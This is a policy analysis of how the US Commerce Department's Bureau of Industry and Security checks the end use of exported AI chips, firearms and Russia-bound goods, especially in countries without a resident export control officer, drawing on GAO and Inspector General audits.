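# End-Use Monitoring of Exported US AI Chips in Countries Without an Export Control Officer

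## How end-use checks work and where the officers are

In end-use monitoring, US officials visit a foreign company that has bought a sensitive American item, or wants to buy one, and try to establish that the company is what it claims to be and that the item is where it should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for monitoring dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS prefers to assign these visits to export control officers, who are enforcement officials based at US embassies and consulates abroad. The BIS *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven such positions, so most countries have no officer of their own.

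### Chips, licenses and diversion

Advanced AI chips are data center processors. Most descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images. They do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, as required both to train a large AI model and to run it for many users. They normally travel inside servers, which are ordinary freight that anyone with a truck can deliver to a buyer.

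The United States restricts these chips because they could help China develop military systems that run on AI, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has revised them since. The latest revision, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It extends the controls to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

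A license is BIS's permission for a particular export, often with conditions. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and recommend approval, denial or return without action, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements between them. Whether a chip needs a license depends largely on where it is going and who is buying it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the destinations that require a license as three groups of countries, including China, that US rules single out over national security, missile technology or an arms embargo. Since November the list also includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers whose parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Many other destinations need no license, but US rules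 also cover later re-export to another country and, in some cases, transfer to a new user in the same country.

Diversion works because export rules differ by destination. A buyer in China who cannot get a license might find or set up a company in a country that can lawfully receive the chips. That company orders servers in its own name, and the exporter screens it, finds nothing wrong and ships. After delivery, somebody repacks the servers and sends them to China, perhaps through another country, while the US paperwork still records a lawful sale. The route alone is weak evidence of diversion, because transshipment (sending goods to their destination through a third country) is a normal part of trade.

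How much of this happens is hard to measure, but prosecutors have brought large cases. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee of an indictment charging three people in a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the bureau's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), testified that violators hide behind increasingly complex international networks and take advantage of the small number of enforcement staff. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) puts the smuggling at billions of dollars' worth of chips, often moved through shell companies and middlemen in places with little enforcement capacity. All three sources were arguing for more money for BIS, so they had an interest in describing it as overstretched.

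### The five steps

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes an end-use check step by step. The auditors compiled the account from staff interviews; BIS had no document that covered the whole process. Export compliance specialists, who are desk analysts, choose the checks and record the results, while export control officers make the visits.

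The process begins with targeting. Guided by an annual BIS strategy, a specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for shipments, buyers or destinations that look risky, then submits the proposed checks for approval. The specialist then asks the exporter for the license with its conditions, the export declaration, an air waybill or invoice, a product description and any photographs. The officer uses these documents to establish what should be on site. BIS does not require the specialist to obtain them, and an officer who travels without them has less to compare the site against.

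To schedule the check, the specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. The check is no longer secret at that point, so a company has some time to conceal any wrongdoing before the visit.

An export control officer usually carries out the inspection, which takes place in person at the shipment's final destination. Where no officer is available, BIS can send special agents from the United States, including teams on Sentinel trips, which are visits of about two weeks for this purpose. The inspector tries to account for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence. For AI servers, that means checking that the machines are at the right address and that the right user is using them. Seeing a server in its rack is much better evidence of where it is than of who is using it,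 because a customer in another country can rent the computing power over the internet.

To document the check, the specialist enters the results, a recommended rating and any follow-up into the BIS case system. The May audit gives the deadline as five days after the check. A companion report on China, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), cites a 2020 BIS guide that allows five days for a bad result and ten for a good one, counted from the day the officer's results arrive. A supervisor then sets the final rating and closes the file. Because the supervisor has not seen the site and relies on the trip report, the rating will be poorly supported if the report lacks detail, whoever made the visit.

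In the last step, reporting, the specialist responds to a bad result by adding the parties to the appropriate lists and, if the rating warrants it, starting the process that can lead to an investigation.

### Before the license and after the shipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of end-use check. It does a pre-license check while an application is pending, to find out whether the foreign party is genuine. It does a post-shipment verification after the goods have left, to confirm that the right party received them and uses them lawfully. By BIS's definition, a post-shipment verification can follow any export under its rules, including one that needed no license.

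A pre-license check can keep chips from leaving the United States, but the officer can examine only the company and its plans, so a well-prepared front company with an office and a plausible business could pass. A post-shipment verification can reveal that servers are missing, but by then they may be in China. BIS would then have a reason to refuse the next order and perhaps a case to prosecute.

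A pre-license check also requires a license application. Where the rules require no license, BIS can check only after the goods have shipped. This was usually the case for chip sales to Malaysia, Thailand and the other three countries before the November 2026 rule.

In a separate report on firearms exports, which pass through the same BIS system, GAO found that a pre-license check has to take place within 14 days of the request. An officer who lives nearby can meet that deadline, but a team from the United States typically cannot, because it has to book travel and appointments weeks ahead. Countries that depend on visiting teams therefore get mostly post-shipment verifications.

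### Three ratings

A favorable rating means that the end user complies fully with the license terms and the export rules. BIS takes no further action.

An unfavorable rating means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion of the item to another user or place. The specialist must then put the parties on a nonpublic internal watch list and open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry into whether BIS should bring a criminal or administrative case. A license application that includes a party on the watch list gets a closer review, which can end in denial. BIS also uses the list to pick targets for later checks.

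The third rating, unverified, means that the officer could not complete the check. The company may have refused to cooperate, closed off part of its site, no longer been at its address, or been unable to show what happened to the goods. This is weaker evidence than an unfavorable rating, since an honest firm that has moved can look much like an abandoned shell company. The specialist adds the parties to the watch list and can nominate them for the Unverified List, a public register of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Exporters cannot use license exceptions (standing permissions that replace an individual license) to ship to a party on that list, and they must get a signed statement from the party before shipping goods that need no license.

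The Entity List, also public, is more severe than any of these. It names parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a license, which BIS usually refuses. No rating puts a company on the list automatically. GAO describes listing as one possible result of end-use monitoring, and several agencies take part in the decision.

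According to the May audit, BIS recorded 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 favorable, 94 unverified and 38 unfavorable, so failure to complete a check was more than twice as common as a finding of misconduct. Analysts had picked these cases for their risk, and few if any concerned AI servers, so the proportions are weak evidence about chips.

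In practice, the consequences were also less certain than the guidance suggests. BIS had opened an investigative lead for 31 of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 involved a party that was never added to the watch list, and only eight led to an entry on the Unverified List. Nomination to that list is discretionary, which explains part of the gap, but for 19 of the checks the specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the party and had not.

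### Why the host country has to agree

BIS cites as the legal basis for its checks 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(7), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and section 734.11 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules it enforces under that act. US law does not give a US official the right to enter a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, because under international law a state's officials may not exercise police powers on another state's territory without its consent. The officer can therefore inspect only where the host government and the company allow it.

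Each export control officer is a BIS special agent who joins the Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's corps of trade diplomats, on a limited appointment. According to a 2026 vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal government's hiring site, an officer reports both to the senior commercial officer at the post and to a program director at BIS. The first appointment lasts two years, with extensions up to five. Besides making checks, the officer trains host-country officials and local firms in US export rules, briefs the embassy and helps with trade fairs. Some of this work has little to do with inspection, but officers need permission for every visit and so have good reason to build working relationships with the people who grant it. BIS officials told GAO that the local rules for checks can be complex in some regions and that the officers know them best.

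The United States relies on its control over supply because it lacks the legal power to compel a check. A company that turns an officer away risks being rated unverified, which can make future orders from American suppliers more difficult. That threat is serious for a business that depends on American chips, but it has little effect on a front company that has already shipped its servers to China and plans to dissolve. If a company is willing to be checked but its own government blocks the visit, the officer cannot complete the check, and the company may still be rated unverified.

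### The posts

The table below follows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page as of July 2026. The Helsinki and Taipei posts are recent; an April 2024 copy of the page lists only the other nine positions. The right-hand column gives the countries for which each office publishes information on local trade controls.

| Post | Positions | Countries listed under the office |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
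| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 | none |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU member states, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 | none |

BIS also has an export control analyst in Ottawa, who is not an export control officer. Any of these positions can be vacant between appointments.

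The right-hand column is a poor guide to the regions that officers cover. It still lists Taiwan under Hong Kong, although Taipei now has its own position, and it lists no countries under Helsinki, so it is probably older than the newest posts. It may also be incomplete. According to the findings in a June 2026 draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), export control officers conducted more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024.

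More posts may open, or may already have opened. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer* (2026) is a March notice for a Commerce Department post in Astana, Kazakhstan. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026), published at the end of May, lists Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul. None of these six cities was on the BIS list in July. Under the May notice, the hiring official will choose the city based on where the need is greatest, so there may not be an officer for each of the five cities.

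In July 2026 Kessler said that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, more than twice the eleven positions on the list, but gave no breakdown by title or location. The 25 may include other kinds of staff, or funded positions that are still vacant. Until BIS publishes a newer list, only the eleven listed positions have known locations.

### Three levels of coverage

Whether a country "has an officer" can mean different things, and three countries from the November 2026 rule illustrate them.

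Singapore has a resident officer at the embassy who can visit a local company at short notice, go back if the door is locked, and complete a pre-license check within the 14 days. A resident officer also learns things that are hard to pick up on a trip. One officer told GAO that knowing local business practices and trade flows made it easier to spot warning signs in a transaction.

Malaysia has no resident export control officer but is listed under the Singapore office, so an export control officer with some knowledge of the region can still make the check. The vacancy notices list frequent travel for this purpose as part of the job. Singapore has only one position, so a day spent in Johor takes the officer away from all other work in the region.

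Brazil has no export control officer, and neither do its neighbors. BIS lists it, along with Argentina and Canada, among the countries that no export control office covers. According to GAO, most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere also lacked coverage in October 2024. BIS can still check companies in these countries, but it has to send agents from the United States or ask diplomats, who generally lack investigative experience.

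The remaining two countries in the rule, Indonesia and Thailand, have no resident officer. BIS's page mentions neither, so it is unclear from the page whether they belong to Singapore's region. Of the five countries that BIS says carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, one has a resident officer. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed using the intelligence agencies to find diversion routes and expanding end-use checks in countries without a resident officer.

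## Firearms in Latin America and Africa: checks without a resident officer

BIS had been checking buyers in countries without an export control officer for years before the AI Action Plan addressed the problem. The most detailed account of how it does this is a February 2025 GAO report on firearms exports, which examines who makes the visits in Latin America and Africa, what training they have and what other duties they have. The firearms are nonautomatic and semiautomatic rifles, pistols and shotguns. The State Department licensed most of them until March 2020, when BIS took over both the licenses and the checks.

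### Who made the checks

GAO's auditors worked on the report for about twenty months. They read BIS's manuals and the case notes from checks in fiscal years 2021–2023, and analyzed the records in BIS's case system. They interviewed officials at BIS, the State Department and the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department agency that promotes US exports. They also interviewed four current export control officers who had checked buyers of firearms or related items.

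The records covered 310 checks in 58 countries, and 92% of the checks had a favorable result. GAO's report is good evidence about how BIS organizes the work, but it does not show whether a visiting team misses more diversion than a resident officer would, because GAO did not break down the results by who made the visit.

GAO measured the coverage gap using a list of 36 countries that the State Department drew up in April 2024. State judged that firearms sold to private buyers in these countries ran a substantial risk of diversion or misuse, based on factors such as trafficking, corruption and organized crime. In October 2024, 26 of the 36 were outside every export control officer's region. The other ten were in an officer's region, but none had a resident officer. Two-thirds of the countries on the list are in Africa or the Western Hemisphere, and those two regions accounted for 42% of the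 firearms license applications that BIS approved in fiscal years 2021–2023. In one case of diversion, in 2023, an assassin killed a presidential candidate in Ecuador with an American gun that had been lawfully exported to Peru under a BIS license.

BIS had known about the gap since at least 2019, when GAO pointed it out. In 2018, BIS officials had said that they expected more work after the transfer and were well aware of gun trafficking in Latin America. Coverage grew slightly after 2019, as the officer in Dubai took on Kenya, Mauritius and the Seychelles and the officer in Turkey took on Morocco. But BIS had not worked out how many officers it would need to cover the world, and Commerce first requested money for officers in Latin America in its fiscal year 2025 budget.

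Export control officers made about 55% of the firearms checks, or roughly 170 of the 310. Special agents on Sentinel trips made 38%, and diplomatic staff made the remaining 7%. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies much less on people other than export control officers for its checks overall. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on all kinds of goods in 73 countries that year, and export control officers made about 88% of them. The two percentages come from different years, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, BIS's arrangements are probably under the most strain in firearms checks.

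### Sentinel trips

A Sentinel team has two special agents, according to a March 2026 letter from BIS that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General printed with its May audit. The agents have investigated crimes and know the export rules, and many export control officers come from their ranks. Sentinel teams made firearms checks in 16 countries in fiscal years 2021–2023. More than half of their checks were in the Western Hemisphere and nearly a third were in Africa. Five of the 16 countries were in an officer's region, so BIS sometimes sends a team even where an officer could in principle go.

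BIS officials told GAO that the agents are probably unfamiliar with the country or region they visit, and GAO concluded that a team using sound investigative methods might still miss something that a person who knew the local market would notice. That is plausible, but GAO gives no example of it happening. The evidence about timing is firmer. Teams can seldom arrange a trip within the 14-day limit, so they made only four pre-license checks on firearms in the three years.

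The timing of funding also limits the trips, most of which take place between May and September. The Sentinel program has no budget line of its own, and BIS pays for it only after Congress has passed the annual appropriation and BIS has set aside enough money. Congress often passes the appropriation late, and until then stopgap laws called continuing resolutions keep agencies funded. BIS generally sends no teams while a continuing resolution is in force, which was the case for 345 days of fiscal years 2021–2023, or about a third of the time.

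A distributor that receives a shipment in October may not see an inspector until the following May, and could sell everything before then. BIS guidance allows 60 days for a post-shipment verification, counted from the request for the check. BIS could meet that deadline by making the request just before a trip, long after the goods arrived.

Some checks take place outside scheduled inspection trips. Agents who were in the region for a criminal investigation or a conference made checks while they were there, because another budget had already paid for their flights. This saves money, but the inspectors then go where the investigation or conference is, which may not be where the risk is highest.

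### Checks by diplomats

When neither an export control officer nor a Sentinel team is available, BIS turns to the US embassy. It usually asks a Foreign Commercial Service officer, who works for ITA, or a Foreign Service officer from the State Department if there isn't one. These officers live in the country or region, tend to know how business works there and can reach a company within days, but they generally have no background in criminal investigation and may never have made an end-use check.

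In countries without a resident officer, most of the firearms checks made by the people who filled in were pre-license checks. BIS officials told GAO that they try to request these checks only for high priorities, and that pre-license checks carry the most risk because BIS will issue the license if the result is good. In these countries, BIS therefore assigns the most consequential checks to the people least prepared to do them, because nobody else can get there in time.

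The arrangement is informal. BIS gets the name of someone at the embassy or consulate, contacts that person directly and asks for the visit as a "favor". It prefers people who have done such a visit before. If the person has questions, BIS sends its written procedures and offers to talk by phone. BIS had no agreement with ITA or State about who was qualified, what the visit should include or who would review the work. BIS officials thought an agreement might be unnecessary because they seldom made such requests.

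Diplomatic staff made only seven percent of the checks, but those checks were concentrated in a few places. Staff made firearms checks in 12 countries, and they made every firearms check in eight of them. Eight of the 12 countries were on the high-risk list or under a US arms embargo.

GAO found that foreign nationals employed by ITA at a US embassy or consulate had made at least two firearms checks on their own, in a country that State later listed as high-risk. BIS policy allows this only in extraordinary circumstances and after BIS has approved an exception. None of the BIS and ITA staff GAO interviewed had known about these checks. BIS officials said that they review diplomats' checks and send back poor ones, but GAO could not establish whether a supervisor had looked at these two.

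ITA officers also have a conflict of duties, because their job is to increase American exports. For a fee, ITA will introduce a US company to up to five potential partners in a foreign market. Its officers also recruited foreign buyers for the SHOT Show, a large American trade fair for guns and hunting equipment. An officer who has helped a US manufacturer find a distributor gets credit for promoting exports. If BIS then asks the same officer to inspect that distributor, a bad result could stop the sale.

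ITA officers made 14 firearms checks in ten countries. In 11 of them, the officer who made or helped with the check was also the SHOT Show representative for that country. Four of the 11 were in Brazil, three in El Salvador and two in Kenya. In two cases the officer signed up the buyers as trade fair delegates while still checking them. GAO does not say that any of the 14 results was wrong. But an exporter's competitor, or a prosecutor who later relied on one of these checks, would have reason to doubt it.

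A resident officer does not entirely remove the problem, because export control officers also report to the senior commercial officer at their post. One officer told GAO about helping to organize and accompany delegations to the SHOT Show. Another felt pressure from ITA to take part in an event that might have looked like a conflict of interest, and did not attend. Officers said requests for help are more likely at posts where ITA has only one person.

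Some evidence also favors using embassy staff. The State Department relies mainly on them for its own end-use checks. In fiscal years 2017–2019, when it still controlled these firearms, it made 376 checks and rated 73% of them favorable. In Africa, 40% of the results were unfavorable. GAO warns that the 73% can't be compared directly with BIS's 92% because the items and licensing rules differ. Still, diplomats seem able to find problems when checking buyers is a regular part of the embassy's work. BIS's ad hoc requests may be a bigger weakness than its use of diplomats.

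### Training, manuals and records

Some of the weaknesses that GAO found affect export control officers too, so more posts would not cure them.

BIS had no training course for new officers. Its officials argued that none was necessary because most recruits are BIS agents who have already made checks on Sentinel trips. They also told GAO that a new officer spends a week or two with a departing or former one. None of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with a predecessor in their own region. Two would have liked to, so that they could learn local customs and rules sooner, and had contacted their predecessors on their own. Two had made checks on short assignments elsewhere, but found those places very different from the region they later covered. BIS occasionally hires officers from outside, who may never have made a check or worked with its rules. Officers generally return to the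 United States for training once a year, so a new officer's first return may come months after their first inspection.

Instead of a course, BIS relied on two documents, a set of standard procedures for end-use checks and a handbook for export control officers. Both dated from 2016, and BIS acknowledged that they needed updating. Some officers did not know the procedures existed, and others did not find them useful. One said that every officer wrote up visits in a different format, which makes it harder for a supervisor to compare checks. The manuals also had nothing on building relations with the host government, although all four officers described such work as a main part of the job. BIS gives the same 2016 procedures to diplomats who ask how to make a check.

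BIS could not tell from its case system whether checks happened on time. The system recorded when a supervisor opened and closed each case, but not when someone requested the check, when it took place or when the inspector submitted the report. In a third of the firearms cases, the supervisor opened and closed the file on the same day. Among the rest, pre-license checks took an average of 159 days from opening to closing, and post-shipment verifications took 91. Those delays might have occurred in the field or while the file waited for a supervisor. Without the missing dates, BIS cannot readily tell whether resident officers are faster than the alternatives, although they very likely are.

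Poor follow-up after a visit is a separate problem that a resident officer does little to solve. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that follow-up was late or missing for some checks in China and Hong Kong, where BIS has three officer positions.

### What GAO recommended and what has changed

GAO made 12 recommendations, five to the State Department and seven to Commerce. All five for State and one for Commerce concern reviewing license applications and sharing watch lists. The other six are about end-use checks. GAO asked Commerce to decide whether the regions that no officer covers need one and, if it cannot create new posts, to consider moving existing ones. It also recommended that Commerce train new officers, set formal procedures for requesting help from ITA and from State, guard against conflicting duties, and record the dates needed to show whether checks are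 on time.

Commerce accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. It agreed that a trade officer who makes end-use checks may have a conflict of duties, but disagreed that an export control officer who helps with trade promotion may have one too. GAO held to its view, because an officer who has escorted a group of buyers around a trade fair may later have to inspect them. Commerce still promised written guidance on the subject, along with a formal training program, an updated handbook and agreements with both sets of diplomats. Better records would depend on funding for a five-year overhaul of BIS's computer systems.

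More than a year later, GAO still listed all 12 recommendations as open. As of April 2026, Commerce had sent no update on any of its seven. The one concrete result was a new agreement, signed by State and Commerce in February 2025, to share watch lists until 2029. In another report, GAO had recommended that BIS write a long-term workforce plan. Commerce agreed with that too, but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to that report's recommendations.

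Commerce may have acted without announcing it. Congress has provided money for more officers, and a May 2026 vacancy notice names Panama City and Johannesburg as possible posts. An officer in each city would give BIS a base in both neglected regions. BIS would still have to decide what to do in countries without an officer, which the agreements with ITA and State were meant to settle.

Meanwhile, BIS has loosened the licensing rules. In May 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for licenses to private buyers in the 36 countries it listed as high-risk, and that July it revoked the licenses they already had. Its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), in force since September 30, 2025, abolished the list and the presumption. It also restored the normal four-year term for firearms licenses, which had been cut to one year. BIS argued that the restrictions had cost American manufacturers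 too much and that its ordinary license review gives enough protection.

BIS can still refuse a risky sale, shorten a license or revoke one. It also kept new classification codes that separate semiautomatic guns from other firearms, which should help it choose shipments to check. But a reviewer in Washington needs somebody to visit an unfamiliar gun dealer in Guatemala to find out whether the dealer is genuine. The repeal makes such sales possible again, so there will probably be more buyers to check, and a four-year license gives BIS fewer routine occasions to review each one again.

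### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Budget and travel time limit Sentinel trips for chips as they do for firearms, so a team may be unable to reach a data center within 14 days. BIS has required licenses for advanced chips to Brazil since November 2026, but no officer covers the country. Unless BIS changes its practice, a trade officer at the embassy is most likely to make a pre-license check there, as in the four Brazilian firearms checks that involved the SHOT Show representative.

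Pre-license checks are rare everywhere, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 were pre-license, although officers made most of the visits. A lack of officers therefore cannot be the only reason that BIS seldom visits a buyer before deciding on a license.

The conflict of duties may be worse for chips. ITA told GAO in August 2024 that it had no plans to take part in firearms trade shows for the foreseeable future because it had shifted to strategic priorities, including critical and emerging technologies. Advanced chips fit those priorities much better than firearms do. A single data center order can also be worth more than several years of a country's gun imports, so a trade officer would have more to lose from an unfavorable check.

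In one respect, AI chips are easier to monitor than firearms, because lawful buyers keep them together. US companies exported about $1.03 billion of nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms in fiscal years 2021–2023, and more than two-thirds of that went to resellers. Once a shop has sold the guns, an inspector can examine its records but cannot visit every customer. Servers in lawful use stand in racks, often thousands to a building, so a two-week trip might cover most of the large AI sites in a smaller country. But prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a single conspiracy to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than twice the value of those three years of gun exports.

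AI chips also need a lot of electricity, which allows a remote check that has no equivalent for firearms. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw ten kilowatts or more, so a thousand servers need about ten megawatts before cooling. Few buildings have that much power, and getting a connection takes time and produces a record of permits and contracts. If a new company in São Paulo orders a thousand servers, an analyst in Washington can ask where it will plug them in before anyone travels there.

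This advantage weakens when the buyer is a reseller or rents space in someone else's data center, because the power contract is then in another company's name. It also doesn't help inspectors arrive in time. Servers meant for diversion may spend only a few days in a warehouse, and a team that arrives after that will find them gone.

AI chips are harder to identify than guns. A firearm normally has a serial number on its frame, which an inspector can compare with the export papers in a minute. An AI chip sits inside a closed server, and from the outside a server with restricted chips can look much like one with older chips or none. To be certain, the inspector may have to open the case or have the machine report its hardware, and then interpret the result. A commercial officer is unlikely to know how. A resident export control officer in Brasília could have the same difficulty, because BIS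 requires these officers to have investigative experience or knowledge of the export rules, and neither teaches them to recognize a processor. A planned trip might have an advantage here, since BIS could send an engineer along with the agents.

BIS also learns less about its failures with chips than with guns. When police in another country recover a gun, they can ask for a trace of where it came from. GAO's earlier work found that lawfully exported American guns made up 20% of the firearms recovered and traced in Central America and 7% of those in the Caribbean. These figures give BIS a measure, independent of its own checks, of how many licensed guns end up in the wrong hands. It has no similar measure for chips, because no police force will send Washington the serial number of a server smuggled into a data center in China.

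## Shipments rerouted to Russia: how targets are chosen

An end-use check can uncover diversion only if BIS picks the right company to visit. The best public evidence about how BIS picks companies comes from its efforts to keep American goods out of Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States put strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, and BIS denies license applications for high-risk items going to either country. Russian buyers therefore order through companies in other countries. To find those companies, BIS specialists look for exports that appear lawful but may be shipped onward from countries such as Turkey, Armenia and Georgia. People who smuggle AI chips to China also order through companies in other countries.

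The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined this work in its May 2026 audit, which covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The 676 Russia and Belarus checks were among 2,988 in BIS's case system for those two years. The auditors reviewed all 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified checks, but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which they selected by judgment rather than at random. They also interviewed the eight export compliance specialists who choose the checks and the supervisors who approve them. They had planned to review prosecutions too, but BIS had closed only seven of its 290 Russia and Belarus cases, too few to judge.

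### Searching the export records

*Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020), an earlier audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes several databases that a specialist has to draw on. US Customs and Border Protection runs two of them. The Automated Export System collects exporters' declarations of what they are shipping, to whom and by what transport. The Automated Targeting System compares cargo and travelers with law enforcement and intelligence data. BIS's licensing system holds pending and past license applications. It is of limited use for finding goods on their way to Russia, because many of the electronic parts Russia wants can go to a third country without a license. For those parts, the specialist depends on the export declarations.

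Specialists set filters, run a query and read through the results, often in a spreadsheet. They go through millions of records a year, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The software cannot select candidates for a check based on risk, and a senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some new specialists lack the clearance to query certain systems, so experienced colleagues give them spreadsheets of data from those systems. A new specialist who notices a suspicious buyer in a spreadsheet cannot look for that buyer in records the colleague left out.

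Product codes can narrow the search. In July 2023, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan published a shared list of the items Russia most wants, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. The list grew from 38 items to 50 by February 2024. But it came too late to guide most of the checks in the audit.

BIS's guidance doesn't specify how far back to search, and each specialist chose a different period. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, another up to five years old. In March 2023, a 12-month search would have covered only trade since the invasion, so a company set up in early 2022 to supply Russia would have looked like any other regular customer. Five years of records would have shown that it bought nothing before the war. But old shipments are poor ones to inspect, because the buyer may have already resold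 the parts or built them into products, and the time limit for bringing a case is generally five years. It would make sense to use a long period to find suspicious buyers and a short one to choose which goods to inspect.

That guidance sets priorities for choosing checks. Most of the specialists did not tell the auditors whether they used it, and one was unfamiliar with it. The auditors concluded that most did not know about it or did not use it, which goes slightly beyond the interviews they describe. The guidance may also have been out of date. The auditors reviewed versions from January 2021, February 17, 2022 and May 5, 2023, so for the first 14 months of the war the current version was apparently one that BIS had issued a week before the invasion. BIS supplemented it with separate priority lists for Russia and Belarus.

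Some specialists checked a buyer's trading history and past violations, while others did not describe doing so consistently. None made a risk assessment to identify which products, routes and kinds of buyer in their region were most likely to lead to Russia. They also did not record the analysis behind their choices, so if a dangerous shipment went unchecked, BIS could not later tell whether a specialist had decided against checking it or had never seen it.

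Other BIS offices sometimes used intelligence to suggest companies for the specialists to check, but no written procedure covered this. The AI Action Plan's proposal to use the intelligence agencies would build on this informal practice.

When a specialist found a suspicious shipment in the years the 2020 audit covers, BIS generally went ahead with a post-shipment verification only if the exporter's documents did not resolve the suspicion. In the later audit, supervisors said they reviewed the records for accuracy, but they did not mention checking whether the choice of target fit BIS's priorities.

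The auditors accepted in both reports that some variety in method is reasonable. A search that works for electronics distributors in Hong Kong may not work for freight companies in Finland, and most of the specialists in 2020 had developed their methods over many years. But nobody else can check an unwritten method, or use it when the specialist leaves.

AI servers should be easier to find in these records than ordinary electronics. A large order is worth millions of dollars and would stand out among export declarations, whereas Russian weapons use common parts that factories everywhere buy in bulk. But speed matters more for AI servers, because a specialist reviewing last year's shipments will identify the buyer long after the servers have moved. The audit describes no separate training on chips for the specialists, who learned of changes such as the October 2022 controls on advanced chips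 by email.

### Where the visits went

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a BIS count of 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two fiscal years, almost twice the auditors' 676. Neither source explains the difference. The auditors counted only checks recorded in the case system as primarily about Russia or Belarus, and BIS may have used a broader definition in its answer to the Senate.

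The 1,304 checks took place in 48 countries, nine of which were outside any export control officer's region. Sentinel teams made about 20% of the checks. Only five checks were in Armenia and none in Georgia, although press reports had identified companies in both countries that helped Russia obtain American semiconductors. Four large US chipmakers together exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021.

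Growth that steep can start from a small base, and Armenia may not have been the most important place to look. In June 2024, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that 90% of the American-brand microelectronics reaching Russia went through China (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS, Treasury, State Warn CEOs About Chip Shipments Ending Up in Russia*, 2024). BIS could have had good reason to concentrate on China and Hong Kong. But without a risk assessment, BIS has no document explaining why five checks in Armenia were enough.

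The choice of targets also depends on where officers can travel. BIS officials told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they could carry out checks in a country outside the officers' regions only every two to three years. A specialist who finds a suspicious buyer in such a country may have to wait for the next trip, or choose a less suspicious buyer whom an officer can reach sooner. Completed checks therefore reflect where BIS can send people as well as where it expects diversion.

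### Missing documents and late follow-up

The case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 (71%) of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed. When the auditors asked, the specialists supplied additional documents for 79 of the checks, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the inspector's trip report. The 71% does not apply to all 676 checks, because 132 of the 157 had bad results and the auditors had handpicked the other 25.

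BIS's guidance requires a trip summary in the case system but does not explicitly require other evidence. The software also discourages thorough filing. In August 2024, BIS demonstrated the system to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that staff had to upload documents one at a time and convert Excel files to another format first. The system could not search inside documents, so anyone looking for a company's name had to open each file. A specialist in a hurry had little reason to add photographs and invoices, and supervisors sometimes set the final rating without seeing such evidence.

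BIS also did not follow up reliably after a bad result. BIS officials said that seven unfavorable checks had no investigative lead because staff had taken other action or because oversight was lacking. BIS is supposed to add the parties in an unverified check to its internal watch list within days. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS did so on time for 26 of the 94 checks, took at least 60 days for 53, and had not done so at all for 15. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked about them.

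A license application naming such a company might have received only the ordinary review during a delay of almost two years. BIS blamed its workload at the height of the new Russia sanctions, which is plausible for 2022. In fiscal year 2022, 18 of the 29 unverified checks led to a watch-list entry more than a year late, compared with five of 65 the following year.

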